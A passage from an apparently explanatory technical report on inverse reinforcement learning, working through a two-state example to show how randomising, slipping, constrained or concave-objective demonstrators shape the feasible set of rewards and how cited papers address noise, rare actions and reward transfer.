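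Poiani and colleagues add demonstrators that are not optimal but whose shortfall has a known upper limit. This evidence can narrow the set without removing a dimension. Suppose a second agent in the two-state process moves at every step, and the observer knows that its discounted return is at most 0.1 below the best possible from either state. Starting in state 2, this agent takes the pair (2, move) at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so it loses ξ(2, move) × (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …), or 4/3 of ξ(2, move). The slack ξ(2, move) is therefore at most 0.075. The second agent's behaviour does not further restrict v(1) and v(2), because such evidence limits only the slack of pairs that the optimal demonstrator never takes.

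### When the demonstrator plays everything

If the demonstrator's policy is fully mixed, no state-action pair has positive slack, so the formula reduces to r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), which is pure potential shaping. Every policy then has the same normalised return, (1−γ)μ0·v, and is therefore optimal.

If v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 1 in the two-state process, the rewards are 0 for staying in state 1, −0.5 for moving out of it, 0.5 for staying in state 2 and 1 for moving back. An agent that stays in state 1 receives a total of zero. One that moves to state 2 and remains there receives −0.5 and then 0.5 at every later step. Those later rewards have a discounted value of 0.5 at the start, so the total is again zero. An agent that moves at every step alternates between −0.5 and 1, and its discounted sum is also zero.

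The feasible set of a fully mixed demonstrator contains −r whenever it contains r, so the observer cannot tell whether state 2 is better or worse for the demonstrator than state 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, without safety limits, an observer can identify the reward up to potential shaping if the demonstrator's occupancy measure lies in the relative interior of the polytope, as it does for a fully mixed policy. Under exact optimality this guarantee has little content, since the true reward is itself potential shaping. (If the demonstrator's choices are noisy, the logarithms of its action probabilities enter the formula too, and these do rank actions.)

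A deterministic demonstrator that moves to state 2 and stays there leaves all four dimensions of the reward undetermined. Its feasible set contains every shaping reward, including the zero and uniform ones, because both slacks may be zero. It also contains rewards with both slacks positive, under which the demonstrated policy is strictly better than any other. A demonstrator that randomises in state 1 excludes a positive ξ(1, stay), and one that randomises in state 2 as well also excludes a positive ξ(2, move). Randomising shrinks the feasible set towards the shaping rewards, which every demonstrator's set contains and which rank no policy above another. From each lost dimension, the observer learns only that the two actions in that state are equally good.

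### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward is a function R(s) of the state alone, as in Ng and Russell's work, and the demonstrator is fully mixed, the formula requires the expected v of the next state to be the same for all actions in each state s. A constant v always satisfies this, and no other v does unless the transition probabilities have special structure. This is because the requirement gives |S|(|A|−1) equations, and |S|−1 independent ones are enough to make v constant. The reward is then constant too.

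This can happen even if the demonstrator is not fully mixed. In general, |S|−1 additional played actions are enough, wherever the demonstrator plays them. The two-state process needs only one. With a state-only reward, its tie becomes R(1) = ½ (R(1) + R(2)), so R(1) = R(2). An observer who assumes a state-only reward must conclude that the two states are equally good, just because the demonstrator plays two actions in one of them.

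Special structure can prevent the collapse. If two buttons lead to the same screens with the same probabilities, a demonstrator that presses both imposes no condition on a state-only reward. But if the observer estimates the probabilities from data and finds that the first button leads to screen A rather than screen B 50% of the time and the second button 50.1%, exact consistency forces the two screens to have equal value. A sampling error of a tenth of a percentage point then rules out every reward that gives them different values.

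Metelli and colleagues show that state-only rewards have this instability even with a deterministic demonstrator. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the demonstrated action leads to the first of two states with probability slightly above one half. Lowering that probability to slightly below one half moves the feasible set by a distance of at least 1, however small the drop.

### The same reward under new transitions

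One reason to recover a reward instead of just copying a policy is to use it in an environment with different dynamics, where two rewards that agree perfectly on the original process can disagree.

Suppose "move" from state 1 now fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is. Under the reward with v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 1, moving still gives an immediate reward of −0.5. When the move always succeeded, the discounted value of the next state was 0.5, which exactly offset this. The expected discounted value is now only 0.25, so moving has value −0.25, staying has value 0, and the agent should stay.

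Now take v(1) = 0 and v(2) = −1, which reverses every sign. The reward is 0.5 for moving out of state 1, −0.5 for staying in state 2 and −1 for moving back. Under the original transitions, this reward also makes all actions tie. Under the new ones, an agent that tries to leave state 1 still gets the 0.5, but half the time it avoids state 2, the bad state that the 0.5 offset. An agent that moves at every step gets a total of 0.4, while one that stays gets 0.

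For any exactly consistent reward, the sign of v(1) − v(2) determines which action the agent should prefer in state 1 after the change. The demonstrator's original behaviour gives no information about this sign.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study when all recovered rewards lead to the same behaviour in new environments. They consider demonstrators with a strictly convex penalty, such as one that favours randomness, which makes the optimal policy unique. They prove that all recovered rewards lead to the same behaviour under every transition law close to the original one and all possible safety limits if and only if they differ from the true reward by a constant. Recovering the reward up to potential shaping is not enough, because shaping rewards form an |S|-dimensional family and constants only a one-dimensional one. A corollary is that, with more than one state and no restriction on the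 reward's form, the recovered rewards do not generalise.

Later work studies what additional data would resolve the remaining ambiguity in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for the recovered reward to transfer to any transition law, which requires at least two demonstrators acting under sufficiently different transition laws. A separate condition allows transfer from one demonstrator, but only to transition laws near the original. The paper also analyses how well this works with a finite number of demonstrations, whereas an earlier guarantee by Rolland and others (2022) assumed full access to the demonstrators' policies. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer has a limited budget and chooses the transition laws under which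 to collect demonstrations, so that the estimated reward transfers across a family of them. This method assumes that the reward is linear in unknown parameters and that demonstrators earn a bonus for randomness.

Under exact optimality, a second environment can settle the reward without making it useful. Suppose a fully mixed demonstrator is exactly optimal for one reward both when moving always works and when it fails half the time. The rewards for staying give the same v(1) and v(2) in both environments. The reward for moving out of state 1 must then equal both

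v(1) − 0.5 v(2) and v(1) − 0.25 v(1) − 0.25 v(2),

which is possible only if v(1) = v(2). The observer has now identified the reward up to a constant, so it transfers to any transition law. But it is a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good everywhere.

Behaviour that changes with the transitions is more informative. If the original demonstrator stopped moving out of state 1 once moving became unreliable, the observer could conclude that v(2) is at least v(1).

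### What a solver returns

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that no practical algorithm can output every reward in the feasible set, because there are infinitely many. A program can instead store the constraints and test a given reward against them. To return a single reward, it has to choose one, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues note that a linear programming solver's choice may depend on its objective or on how it breaks ties.

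For the fully mixed demonstrator in the two-state process, if rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, the feasible set is a line segment. At one end, the rewards for (1, stay), (1, move), (2, stay) and (2, move) are 1/6, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. At the other end, they are 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 0. The uniform reward is the midpoint. A solver that searches the corners of the set returns one of the two ends. If moving from state 1 then starts to fail half the time, staying there is better under the reward at one end, and moving is better under the reward at the other.

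### Selection rules

An analyst can replace the solver's arbitrary choice with an explicit rule, such as Ng and Russell's, which separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from others. That rule has no effect in state 1 of the example, because the margin there is zero under every feasible reward, whichever of the two played actions the analyst treats as the demonstrated one. It can only increase ξ(2, move), the slack of the one pair that the demonstrator never takes. If the demonstrator is fully mixed, the rule has no slack to increase.

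Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues propose selecting the reward that maximises the difference in return between the demonstrators' average behaviour and a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse. For an exactly consistent reward, this difference equals the baseline's total slack, Σ d_base(s,a) ξ(s,a), because the terms in v give every policy the same return.

When there is no natural baseline, they suggest the uniform policy. In the two-state process, this policy takes the pair (2, move) with frequency 1/8, so the difference is ξ(2, move)/8. If rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, ξ(2, move) can be at most 1, and the rule selects the rewards 1/3, 0, 2/3 and 0. These rewards give v(1) = 2/3 and v(2) = 4/3, so the agent should stay in state 1 if moving becomes unreliable. That preference comes from the limits on the reward's size, since the rule itself only maximises the slack.

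The rule does not narrow down the feasible rewards if the baseline uses only demonstrated pairs, because the difference is then zero for all of them. This happens if the baseline stays in state 1 for ever. If the demonstrator is fully mixed, it happens with every baseline. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues designed the rule for demonstrators that may fall short of the optimum by a stated amount, where the equalities need not hold exactly.

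The analyst may also bring in outside beliefs about the reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from a prior guess of the demonstrator's costs and look for costs close to it that explain the behaviour. Suppose an analyst believes that only staying in state 2 is rewarded, with a reward of 1. This guess violates the tie. If squared distance measures closeness, the nearest exactly consistent reward is 1/3 for staying in state 1, −1/6 for moving out of it, 5/6 for staying in state 2 and 0 for moving back. Staying in state 2 still has the highest reward. If the demonstrator is fully mixed, the nearest reward gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 in the same order, so moving out of state 2 has a higher reward than staying there. The guess still determines which shaping reward the rule selects, but every policy has the same return under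 that reward.

Averaging over the feasible set avoids favouring any single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the policy with the lowest average shortfall over a set of rewards is the optimal policy for their average, the centroid. They also show that even a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some deterministic policies likelier than others. Their alternative bounds the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards, and gives all deterministic policies equal weight. For a deterministic demonstrator that is exactly optimal, the rescaled centroid in visited states is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other.

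Their closed form for exact optimality does not cover randomising demonstrators, which they handle with models of noisy choice. A randomising demonstrator's feasible set has fewer dimensions than the space of all possible rewards, so any prior that spreads its weight smoothly over that space gives the set probability zero. An analyst can still average the rewards within the set. In the two-state process, let v(1) and v(2) vary symmetrically around zero and let ξ(2, move) vary independently between zero and some maximum. The values average to zero but the slack does not, so the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for the three demonstrated pairs and 0 for (2, move). Staying and moving in state 1 then have the same immediate reward, and they still tie if moving fails half the time.

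An optimal policy for the centroid reward thus tends to repeat the demonstrated actions instead of reproducing the outcomes they led to. Lazzati and Metelli tested this with a deterministic demonstrator that moved right for a few steps on a 10-by-10 grid and then stopped. They reversed the effect of the arrow actions and computed an optimal policy for the centroid reward. This policy repeated the demonstrated actions as far as it could, much like a policy built to match the demonstrator's visit frequencies as closely as possible. With a fully mixed demonstrator, an average that gives r and −r equal weight is zero everywhere, so it doesn't favour even the demonstrated actions.

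## What does one rare or mistaken action do to the result?

An action belongs to the demonstrator's support whether the demonstrator takes it half the time or once in a million steps. Each additional action in the support removes a dimension from the feasible set, so the set changes abruptly when an action's probability rises from zero to any positive number.

Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and a demonstrator in the two-state process moves to state 2 at once and stays there. This behaviour is exactly consistent with a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1, 1 for staying in state 2 and −1 for the other two pairs. Now let the demonstrator stay in state 1 with a small probability q each time it is there. Every exactly consistent reward must then satisfy the tie

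r(1, stay) = ½ (r(1, move) + r(2, stay)).

The reward above has −1 on the left and 1 on the right. If the observer changed each entry by less than 1, the left side would stay negative and the right side positive, so at least one entry must change by at least 1. Setting all three entries to zero is enough. The required change is the same whether q is one in ten or one in a billion.

### How far the set moves

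The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of rewards is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. In the example, one rare action moves the feasible set by a Hausdorff distance of exactly 1. This is the largest possible distance when rewards lie between −1 and 1, because the zero reward belongs to every feasible set and is within 1 of every other reward.

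The bound that Metelli and colleagues prove for processes with H steps has the same feature. The distance between two feasible sets is at most 2ρ/(1+ρ), where ρ is the largest of a set of values, one for each state, action and step h. Each value is the difference in transition probabilities, plus 1 if only one of the two demonstrators plays the action, all multiplied by H−h+1, the number of steps left. If one demonstrator plays a single additional action, even at the last step, ρ is at least 1 and so is the bound. The theorem then gives no information, because the distance cannot exceed 1.

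A construction in the appendix of the same work shows that a tighter bound could not remove the problem. An agent passes through two initial states and arrives at random in one of several ordinary states. Every action there leads to the same final state, which the agent never leaves. One demonstrator always plays the action a0. The other does too, except that in one ordinary state, at one step, it plays a* with probability π_min. Because the second demonstrator plays both actions there, both must be optimal, and since they lead to the same state, their immediate rewards must be equal. The first demonstrator's feasible set includes a reward of 1 for a0 and −1 for a*. The nearest equal pair is 0 and 0, so the distance between the two feasible sets is at least 1, however small π_min is.

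Seeing the demonstrator take a new action removes rewards from the feasible set and never adds any, because every reward that fits the demonstrator with the additional action also fits the one without it. The removed rewards are all wrong if the demonstrator is exactly optimal, but they include the true reward if the action was a mistake.

### How many observations it takes to rule out a rare action

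A finite record may omit an action that the demonstrator rarely plays. Metelli and colleagues calculate how many observations an observer needs when it can ask for the demonstrator's action in any state. If the demonstrator is deterministic, one observation per state is enough. If it randomises, the observer can never be certain that it has seen every action, because n observations all miss an action of probability p with probability (1−p)^n. With p = 0.01, the observer needs 299 observations in a state to bring this probability below 5%.

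Their lower bound applies to any method that, with probability at least 1−δ, returns a set within 1/2 of the true feasible set. For a policy that does not change over time, in a suitably hard process with S states, such a method needs on average at least

S × log(1/δ) / (4 × log(1/(1−π_min))) observations.

The theorem requires at least seven states and three steps, with δ below 1/16. With S = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 745 observations if the demonstrator plays every action in its support at least 1% of the time, and about 7,486 if the minimum is 0.1%. If the policy can change from step to step, the observer must check every state at every step, and the bound for 20 steps and a 1% minimum is about 7,450. Sampling every state, action and step equally often matches these rates up to logarithmic factors.

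The desired accuracy does not appear in the formula because an observer who misses an action can be wrong by the full distance of 1. A slightly wrong transition probability shifts the feasible set only slightly, and the number of observations needed to estimate these probabilities grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

The calculation assumes that the observer knows π_min, the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator plays any action. Without this assumption the problem is not learnable. Suppose an observer collects n observations and the demonstrator plays some action with probability 1/(100n). The action appears in the record with probability at most 1%, and if it does not appear, the record looks exactly like that of a demonstrator who never plays it. The two demonstrators' feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart, so no estimate can be closer than 1/2 to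 both. This argument works for every n, so the lower bound goes to infinity as π_min goes to zero.

### Slips

Metelli and colleagues' theory allows a demonstrator to randomise but assumes that every action it plays is optimal. Real demonstrators also press the wrong button, misread a sign or lose concentration. Under exact consistency, the observer has to treat each mistake as a choice between equally good actions.

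A demonstrator who slips on 1% of choices has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of slipping at least once in 100 visits to a state. Each slip onto a new action adds a false tie. In the two-state process, suppose the true reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else. The demonstrator intends to move to state 2 at once and stay there, but stays in state 1 once by mistake. Under the true reward, the left side of the resulting tie is 0 and the right side is ½, so the true reward is no longer in the feasible set.

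An agent that learns from any of the remaining rewards may stay in state 1 forever and earn nothing under the true reward, even though the demonstrator made the mistake only once.

The tie is wrong by as much as the demonstrator loses through the mistake. If a driver takes the wrong motorway exit, the observer infers that the two exits are equally good, and is wrong by a minute if the driver loses a minute or by two hours if the driver loses two hours. Exact consistency therefore distorts the reward most when the demonstrator makes serious mistakes, which a skilled demonstrator makes least often.

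More data makes the result worse. Suppose a process has ten states with two actions each, and the demonstrator intends to play one particular action in each state but plays the other 1% of the time.

| Visits to each state | Probability of a slip in a given state | Expected number of false ties | Probability of a slip in all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 6.3 | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
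| 500 | 99% | 9.9 | 94% |

Once the record contains a slip in every state, only potential shaping rewards remain. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state, usually only constant rewards remain after nine slips.

If the demonstrator in the two-state process slips 1% of the time in both states, its expected discounted return under the true reward is about 0.98, close to the best possible return of 1. An observer who notices both kinds of slip still has to conclude that the demonstrator has no preference among policies.

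The observer also gets no warning that something has gone wrong, because the feasible set is never empty and so any recorded behaviour is consistent with exact optimality. A set that contains only trivial rewards might make an analyst suspicious, but a demonstrator who really is indifferent between all actions would produce the same set.

### Imperfect demonstrators in earlier and later work

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled how people drive and navigate, using data they described as "inherently noisy and imperfect". They replaced exact optimality with a probability distribution over sequences of decisions, so a detour can be an unlikely event instead of proof that the driver was indifferent between routes.

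Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010), in *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, studied the whole set of solutions. For processes with finitely many states and actions, they examined which constraints the observer can place on the reward when given an optimal policy, a perturbed policy or an incomplete one. Their description of the solution set also allowed them to write non-trivial rewards in closed form. Exact consistency does not distinguish an optimal policy from a perturbed one, because it treats whatever the demonstrator did as optimal.

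Pooling data from several people creates more opportunities for false ties. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues give a condition under which a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the joint feasible set. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator took, and let Z be the number of pairs that the earlier ones did take. The set must shrink if the shortfall that the analyst allows the new demonstrator is less than α/Z. With exact optimality the allowed shortfall is zero, so any positive α is enough, and a single novice who tries one new action once can shrink the set left by a hundred experts. The theorem assumes that the allowed shortfalls are correct. If the analyst labels the novice as exactly optimal, the novice's data may remove the true reward.

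Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that standard imitation methods treat mixed data as uniform and therefore inherit the faults of the weaker demonstrators. Their method estimates each demonstrator's skill, so the analyst need not know it in advance. Someone could also insert bad demonstrations on purpose. Alipanah's thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (2025), studies this for the probabilistic method. Under exact consistency, an attacker would need very little data. In the process with ten states and two actions, ten planted actions, one in each state, would make every policy optimal, however many genuine recordings the observer had.

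### Errors in the recording

Recording errors can also create a false tie, even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. If a sensor misreports the action 1% of the time, a demonstrator who always presses the left of two buttons will appear to press the right one in about 1% of the records.

The transition rule reveals some of these errors. In the two-state process, "move" in state 2 cannot lead back to state 2, so an observer who sees that sequence in the record knows that the action or the state is wrong. If both buttons lead to the same screen, the observer cannot detect the error this way.

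Wang and colleagues treat recording errors in systems with continuous states and actions. They assume that each measured state and action equals the true one plus random noise, and that the analyst knows the noise distribution from calibrating the sensors. They cite earlier work showing that fitting the optimality conditions directly to noisy data gives a cost estimate that does not converge to the true cost as the data grow. Their method first uses the noise distribution and the system's dynamics to estimate the moments (averages of powers and products of the state and action variables) of the true occupancy measure. It then fits the cost to these moments, and they prove that the resulting estimate is consistent.

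An analyst with a finite set of actions can make a similar correction. Suppose the sensor swaps the two buttons with probability 0.01. If the true share of right presses is x, the recorded share is 0.01 + 0.98x on average, and the analyst can solve for x. However, the recorded share varies by chance. If the true share is zero, 1,000 presses produce 10 false records on average but could easily produce 13, which gives a corrected share of 0.3%. Under exact consistency, 0.3% has the same effect as 30%, so the analyst still has to decide whether to count 0.3% as zero.

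### Dropping rare actions

The simplest remedy is a frequency threshold. For each state, the analyst calculates the share of visits on which the demonstrator took each action, discards every action whose share is below some number τ, and computes the feasible set from the rest. The threshold must apply to this share rather than to the occupancy measure d(s,a), because every action in a rarely visited state would have an occupancy below τ.

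An analyst who sets no threshold is in effect using a threshold of zero. For example, the program that Kim, Zhang and colleagues designed for recorded data automatically gives a reward of zero to every state-action pair with zero frequency, so it doesn't need a list of those pairs. This automatic assignment applies to a pair only if the demonstrator never took that action in that state, even by accident.

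A threshold can fail by keeping a slip, which creates a false tie, or by discarding a deliberate action, which loses a true one. Suppose a slip has probability 1%, a deliberate but uncommon action has probability 5%, and the threshold τ is 3%. After 100 visits to the state, the slip passes the threshold with probability 8% and the deliberate action falls below it with probability 12%. Across ten such states, the chance of at least one false tie is about 56%. With a threshold, more data improves the result. After 1,000 visits, the slip practically never passes, and the deliberate action is discarded less than once in a thousand cases.

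This improvement depends on τ lying between the rate of slips and the smallest deliberate probability. Metelli and colleagues need to know only the smallest deliberate probability, because their demonstrator does not slip. If a demonstrator deliberately plays one action 1% of the time and plays another by mistake 1% of the time, no threshold separates the two. After a million visits, the observer could estimate both shares very precisely but still would not know which action the demonstrator intended.

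A single slip can also create a false tie in a state with few visits. If the demonstrator visits a state five times and slips once, the slip makes up 20% of the actions there, which is above any reasonable threshold. This happens in about 5% of states visited five times, so a process with 1,000 of them would produce about 49 false ties. The analyst can require a minimum number of visits before accepting a tie, but this would miss true ties in rarely visited states.

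Keeping a mistaken action generally does more damage than discarding a deliberate one. If the analyst discards an optimal action, the feasible set becomes too large but still contains the true reward. If the analyst then selects a reward that creates no additional ties, an agent that learns from it will use only the remaining actions, which are also optimal under the true reward, so it loses nothing in the original environment. If the analyst keeps a mistake that lowered the demonstrator's return, the set excludes the true reward, and the agent may repeat the mistake at every opportunity. A high threshold for keeping actions therefore suits an engineer who wants a competent agent. It is riskier for a scientist who wants to know what an animal values, because a discarded action may be the only evidence that the animal finds two options equally good.

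Discarding slips can also remove useful evidence about what the demonstrator does afterwards. Suppose a demonstrator always intends to stay in state 1, sometimes moves to state 2 by mistake, and then moves straight back. Without the slip, the policy never reaches state 2, so the feasible set based on return no longer requires moving back to be the better action there. The analyst can keep this evidence by discarding the slip in state 1 but still requiring the demonstrator's usual action in state 2 to be optimal from that state.

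If the observer can ask questions, it may not need a threshold. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) considers two kinds of data: actions sampled from the demonstrator's policy, and answers to whether the demonstrator ever plays a given action. The paper imposes an additional "well-posedness" condition on the policy only for sampled actions. With yes-or-no answers, a rare action takes no more questions to identify than a common one. A person can also say that they pressed a button by mistake, which counting button presses would not reveal. The observer cannot get such answers from animals or old recordings.

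## What can make a demonstrator randomise without being indifferent?

A slip creates a false tie because the demonstrator did something it did not mean to do. But a demonstrator can also take both actions on purpose, make no mistakes, and still prefer one of them. The proof that played actions tie relies on these conditions:

- The demonstrator's return is linear in its occupancy measure.
- Only the dynamics of the process limit the demonstrator, so it may choose any point of the occupancy polytope.
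- The observer records everything the demonstrator sees when it chooses.
- The data come from one demonstrator with one reward and a policy that does not change.
- The demonstrator optimises exactly.
- No other agent adapts to what the demonstrator does.

Slips and any other noise in choice violate the condition of exact optimisation. The other conditions can fail even when the demonstrator always chooses optimally. In that case, the two actions usually still tie on some measure, but it may not be their value under the demonstrator's own reward.

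### A cap on one action

Suppose that staying in state 1 has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0, but a rule limits the frequency of (1, stay) to 7/13. The highest return under this rule is 7/13, which the demonstrator gets by staying with probability 0.7. A deterministic policy that obeys the rule can never stay in state 1, so it earns nothing. The demonstrator therefore randomises even though it strictly prefers staying. Without the rule, staying would have an action value of 2 and moving 0.5.

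The demonstrator's occupancy measure is an average of the occupancy measures of two policies. One of these policies, staying in state 1 for ever, has a higher return but breaks the rule, so the proof of the tie fails here.

A process with limits of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process. Each limit has the form c·d ≤ b, where c(s,a) is the cost of a state-action pair and b is the budget. The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract the cost, weighted by a multiplier λ ≥ 0, from the reward r. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the usual training method, in which an agent learns from r − λc while the algorithm adjusts λ. With the right λ, the demonstrator's policy is optimal for r − λc without any limit, so the forced tie applies to this adjusted reward.

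In the example, the cost is 1 for (1, stay) and 0 for the other pairs. If the multiplier λ on this cost were below 1, the demonstrator would still always stay, and if it were above 1, it would never stay, so λ = 1. The adjusted reward is then zero everywhere, so all policies have the same return.

A less extreme case is a reward of 1 for staying in either state and 0 for moving. Without the cap, the action values in state 1 are 2 for staying and 1 for moving. With the cap, the 70/30 policy is the only optimal one, because it stays in state 1 as often as the cap allows and otherwise stays in state 2. The Lagrange multiplier on the cap is 0.5, and the adjusted reward is 0.5 for staying in state 1, 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for moving. The original derivation used this same adjusted reward to illustrate the tie.

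An observer who doesn't know about the cap therefore accepts a reward under which state 2 is twice as good as state 1, and rejects the true reward, under which they are equally good. If someone lifts the cap, the demonstrator will stay in state 1 for ever, although the two actions are still equally good under the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that some policies that are optimal for the adjusted reward may break the limit unless the objective includes a strictly convex penalty. In the example, staying in state 1 for ever is optimal for the adjusted reward but breaks the cap. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that standard inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safe behaviour.

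If the observer knows that the cap exists and is binding, the theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour adds any non-negative multiple of c to the feasible rewards. The tie becomes an inequality:

r(1, stay) ≥ ½ (r(1, move) + r(2, stay)).

The observer learns that the demonstrator likes staying at least as much as moving, and the feasible set regains the dimension that the tie had removed.

A process with W limits has an optimal policy that randomises at most W times, counting a state with k played actions as k−1 times. This is because each limit cuts the polytope with one flat surface, and a new corner can appear only where W such surfaces meet a face of dimension W or less. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), which models the allocation of patients to treatments as a constrained process, derives a bound of this kind from a theorem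 in Altman's 1999 book. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a sharper result by Feinberg and Rothblum, that an agent can reach the optimum by drawing one of W+1 deterministic policies at the start, each of which differs from the next in exactly one state. In the example, the two policies differ only in state 1.

An observer can use the bound as a partial test. Suppose a demonstrator plays two actions in each of ten states and faces one known cap. Its minimal face has dimension 10, and the policies on that face that use the same amount of the budget as the demonstrator form a set of dimension at least 9. These policies must all have the same return under the true reward. So the cap can account for at most one of the ten additional actions, and the demonstrator is indifferent along at least nine dimensions.

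An outright ban doesn't lead to mixing, because it only removes actions and the process that remains has a deterministic optimal policy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) takes unlabelled trajectories from demonstrators who have different preferences but face the same hard constraints. It sorts the trajectories into groups and recovers the shared constraints and each group's reward weights. If the constraints are bans, this method would have to attribute a 70/30 split to different preferences or noise. The 2023 work on safety constraints also covers budgets. If several demonstrators stay within a linear budget, so does every average of their occupancy measures. The method uses this fact to recover a set of behaviour that is certain to be safe, even though the rewards are unknown.

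### Objectives that favour a mixture

Some demonstrators care about the whole pattern of their behaviour. A person may want to spend some time at home and some outdoors, with each extra hour in either place worth less than the last. In concave utility reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a concave function F(d) of its occupancy measure d instead of the linear r·d. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives several examples, including an objective that penalises squared distance to an expert's occupancy measure and one that penalises violating limits.

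Suppose the two-state demonstrator maximises

F(d) = 7 log d(1, stay) + 6 log d(2, stay).

Any policy that never stays in one of the states, including every deterministic policy, has a value of minus infinity. The 70/30 policy is better than every other policy.

A first-order condition shows what ties. The polytope is convex, so the demonstrator could take a small step from its occupancy measure d towards any other point d'. Such a step changes F by approximately the step size times ∇F(d)·(d' − d), where ∇F(d) lists the rates at which F changes with each frequency. If d is optimal, no step can increase F, and therefore

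∇F(d)·d' ≤ ∇F(d)·d for every d' in the polytope.

This condition is the definition of exact consistency, with the gradient ∇F(d) in place of the reward. Since F is concave, the condition is also sufficient. In the example, the gradient is 7 ÷ (7/13) = 13 for staying in state 1, 6 ÷ (3/13) = 26 for staying in state 2, and 0 for moving. This is again a multiple of the reward that illustrated the tie. The demonstrator is indifferent to a very small shift between staying and moving, but any large shift makes it worse off. An agent trained on the gradient as if it were a fixed reward could stay in state 1 forever, which is the worst possible outcome for the demonstrator.

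*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) uses an earlier lemma to show that, in general, no fixed reward r(s,a) has the same optimal policies as a concave objective. The example confirms this, because a fixed reward never makes a randomising policy uniquely optimal.

They also prove that the true reward can lie outside the standard feasible set. In their example, a ship's captain values three ports at 10, 5 and 1 and shark-infested water at −100. The ship always goes where the captain steers it, but the captain is tired and knows that mistakes are likely. With unlimited attention, the only optimal policy would be a direct route to the best port. The tired captain takes a more forgiving, somewhat random route to the second-best port. The captain's objective includes a penalty for departing from a low-effort habit. The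 standard method leaves this penalty out, so it cannot recover the captain's values from any amount of data.

Robust objectives work in a similar way. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't know which of two rewards applies. Under the first, staying in state 1 has reward 3 and everything else has reward 0. Under the second, staying in state 2 has reward 7 and everything else has reward 0. The demonstrator maximises its return in the worse case, which is the smaller of 3 d(1, stay) and 7 d(2, stay). Every deterministic policy has a return of 0 in one of the cases, while the 70/30 policy has a return of 21/13 in both. If the demonstrator knew which reward applied, it would strictly prefer staying in one case and moving in the other. It would be indifferent between staying and moving under a weighted average of the two rewards, with weight 7/13 on the first and 6/13 on the second.

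These weights act like the mixed strategy of an opponent who picks the reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses this correspondence between robust problems and two-player games throughout. A deterministic policy is enough if the opponent sees the demonstrator's action before responding, but the demonstrator may need to randomise if both move at the same time.

Not every attitude to risk favours randomising. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies an objective based on conditional value at risk, the average outcome in one tail of the distribution. A risk-seeking agent may need to randomise once to make its outcomes more varied, but an agent that wants to reduce risk has no such need. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an inverse method on ten trajectories from simulated risk-averse agents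 and finds that its reward and policy model fit them better than the alternatives.

Economists have long had an inverse method for concave objectives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to sensors such as radars. An analyst observes what an agent buys at several sets of prices and checks whether any utility function explains all the purchases. If the utility U is concave, increasing and differentiable, then ∇U at the chosen bundle equals a multiplier times the price vector. A shopper who buys both bread and cheese gets equal utility from the last unit of money spent on each, but may well dislike a diet of bread alone.

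The two-state process is a shopping problem of this kind. The polytope allows exactly those combinations of staying frequencies for which

d(1, stay) + 2 d(2, stay) ≤ 1.

Staying in state 1 takes one step and staying in state 2 takes two, because the agent must first use a step to get there. The 70/30 demonstrator uses its whole budget, since 7/13 + 6/13 = 1. If moving out of state 1 starts to fail half the time, staying in state 2 takes three steps on average.

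A demonstrator that was indifferent at the old prices would now stop moving. The demonstrator with the logarithmic objective keeps mixing and stays with probability 7/11, or about 64%, which gives staying frequencies of 7/13 and 2/13. Anyone who observes it in both environments can prove that it was not indifferent, as long as its utility rises with both staying frequencies. At the new prices it could have stayed in state 1 for ever but chose the mixture, so it likes the mixture at least as much. At the old prices the new mixture costs only 11/13 of the budget, so the demonstrator could have had more of both staying frequencies. It therefore strictly prefers its original 70/30 policy to the new mixture, and so also to staying in state 1 for ever.

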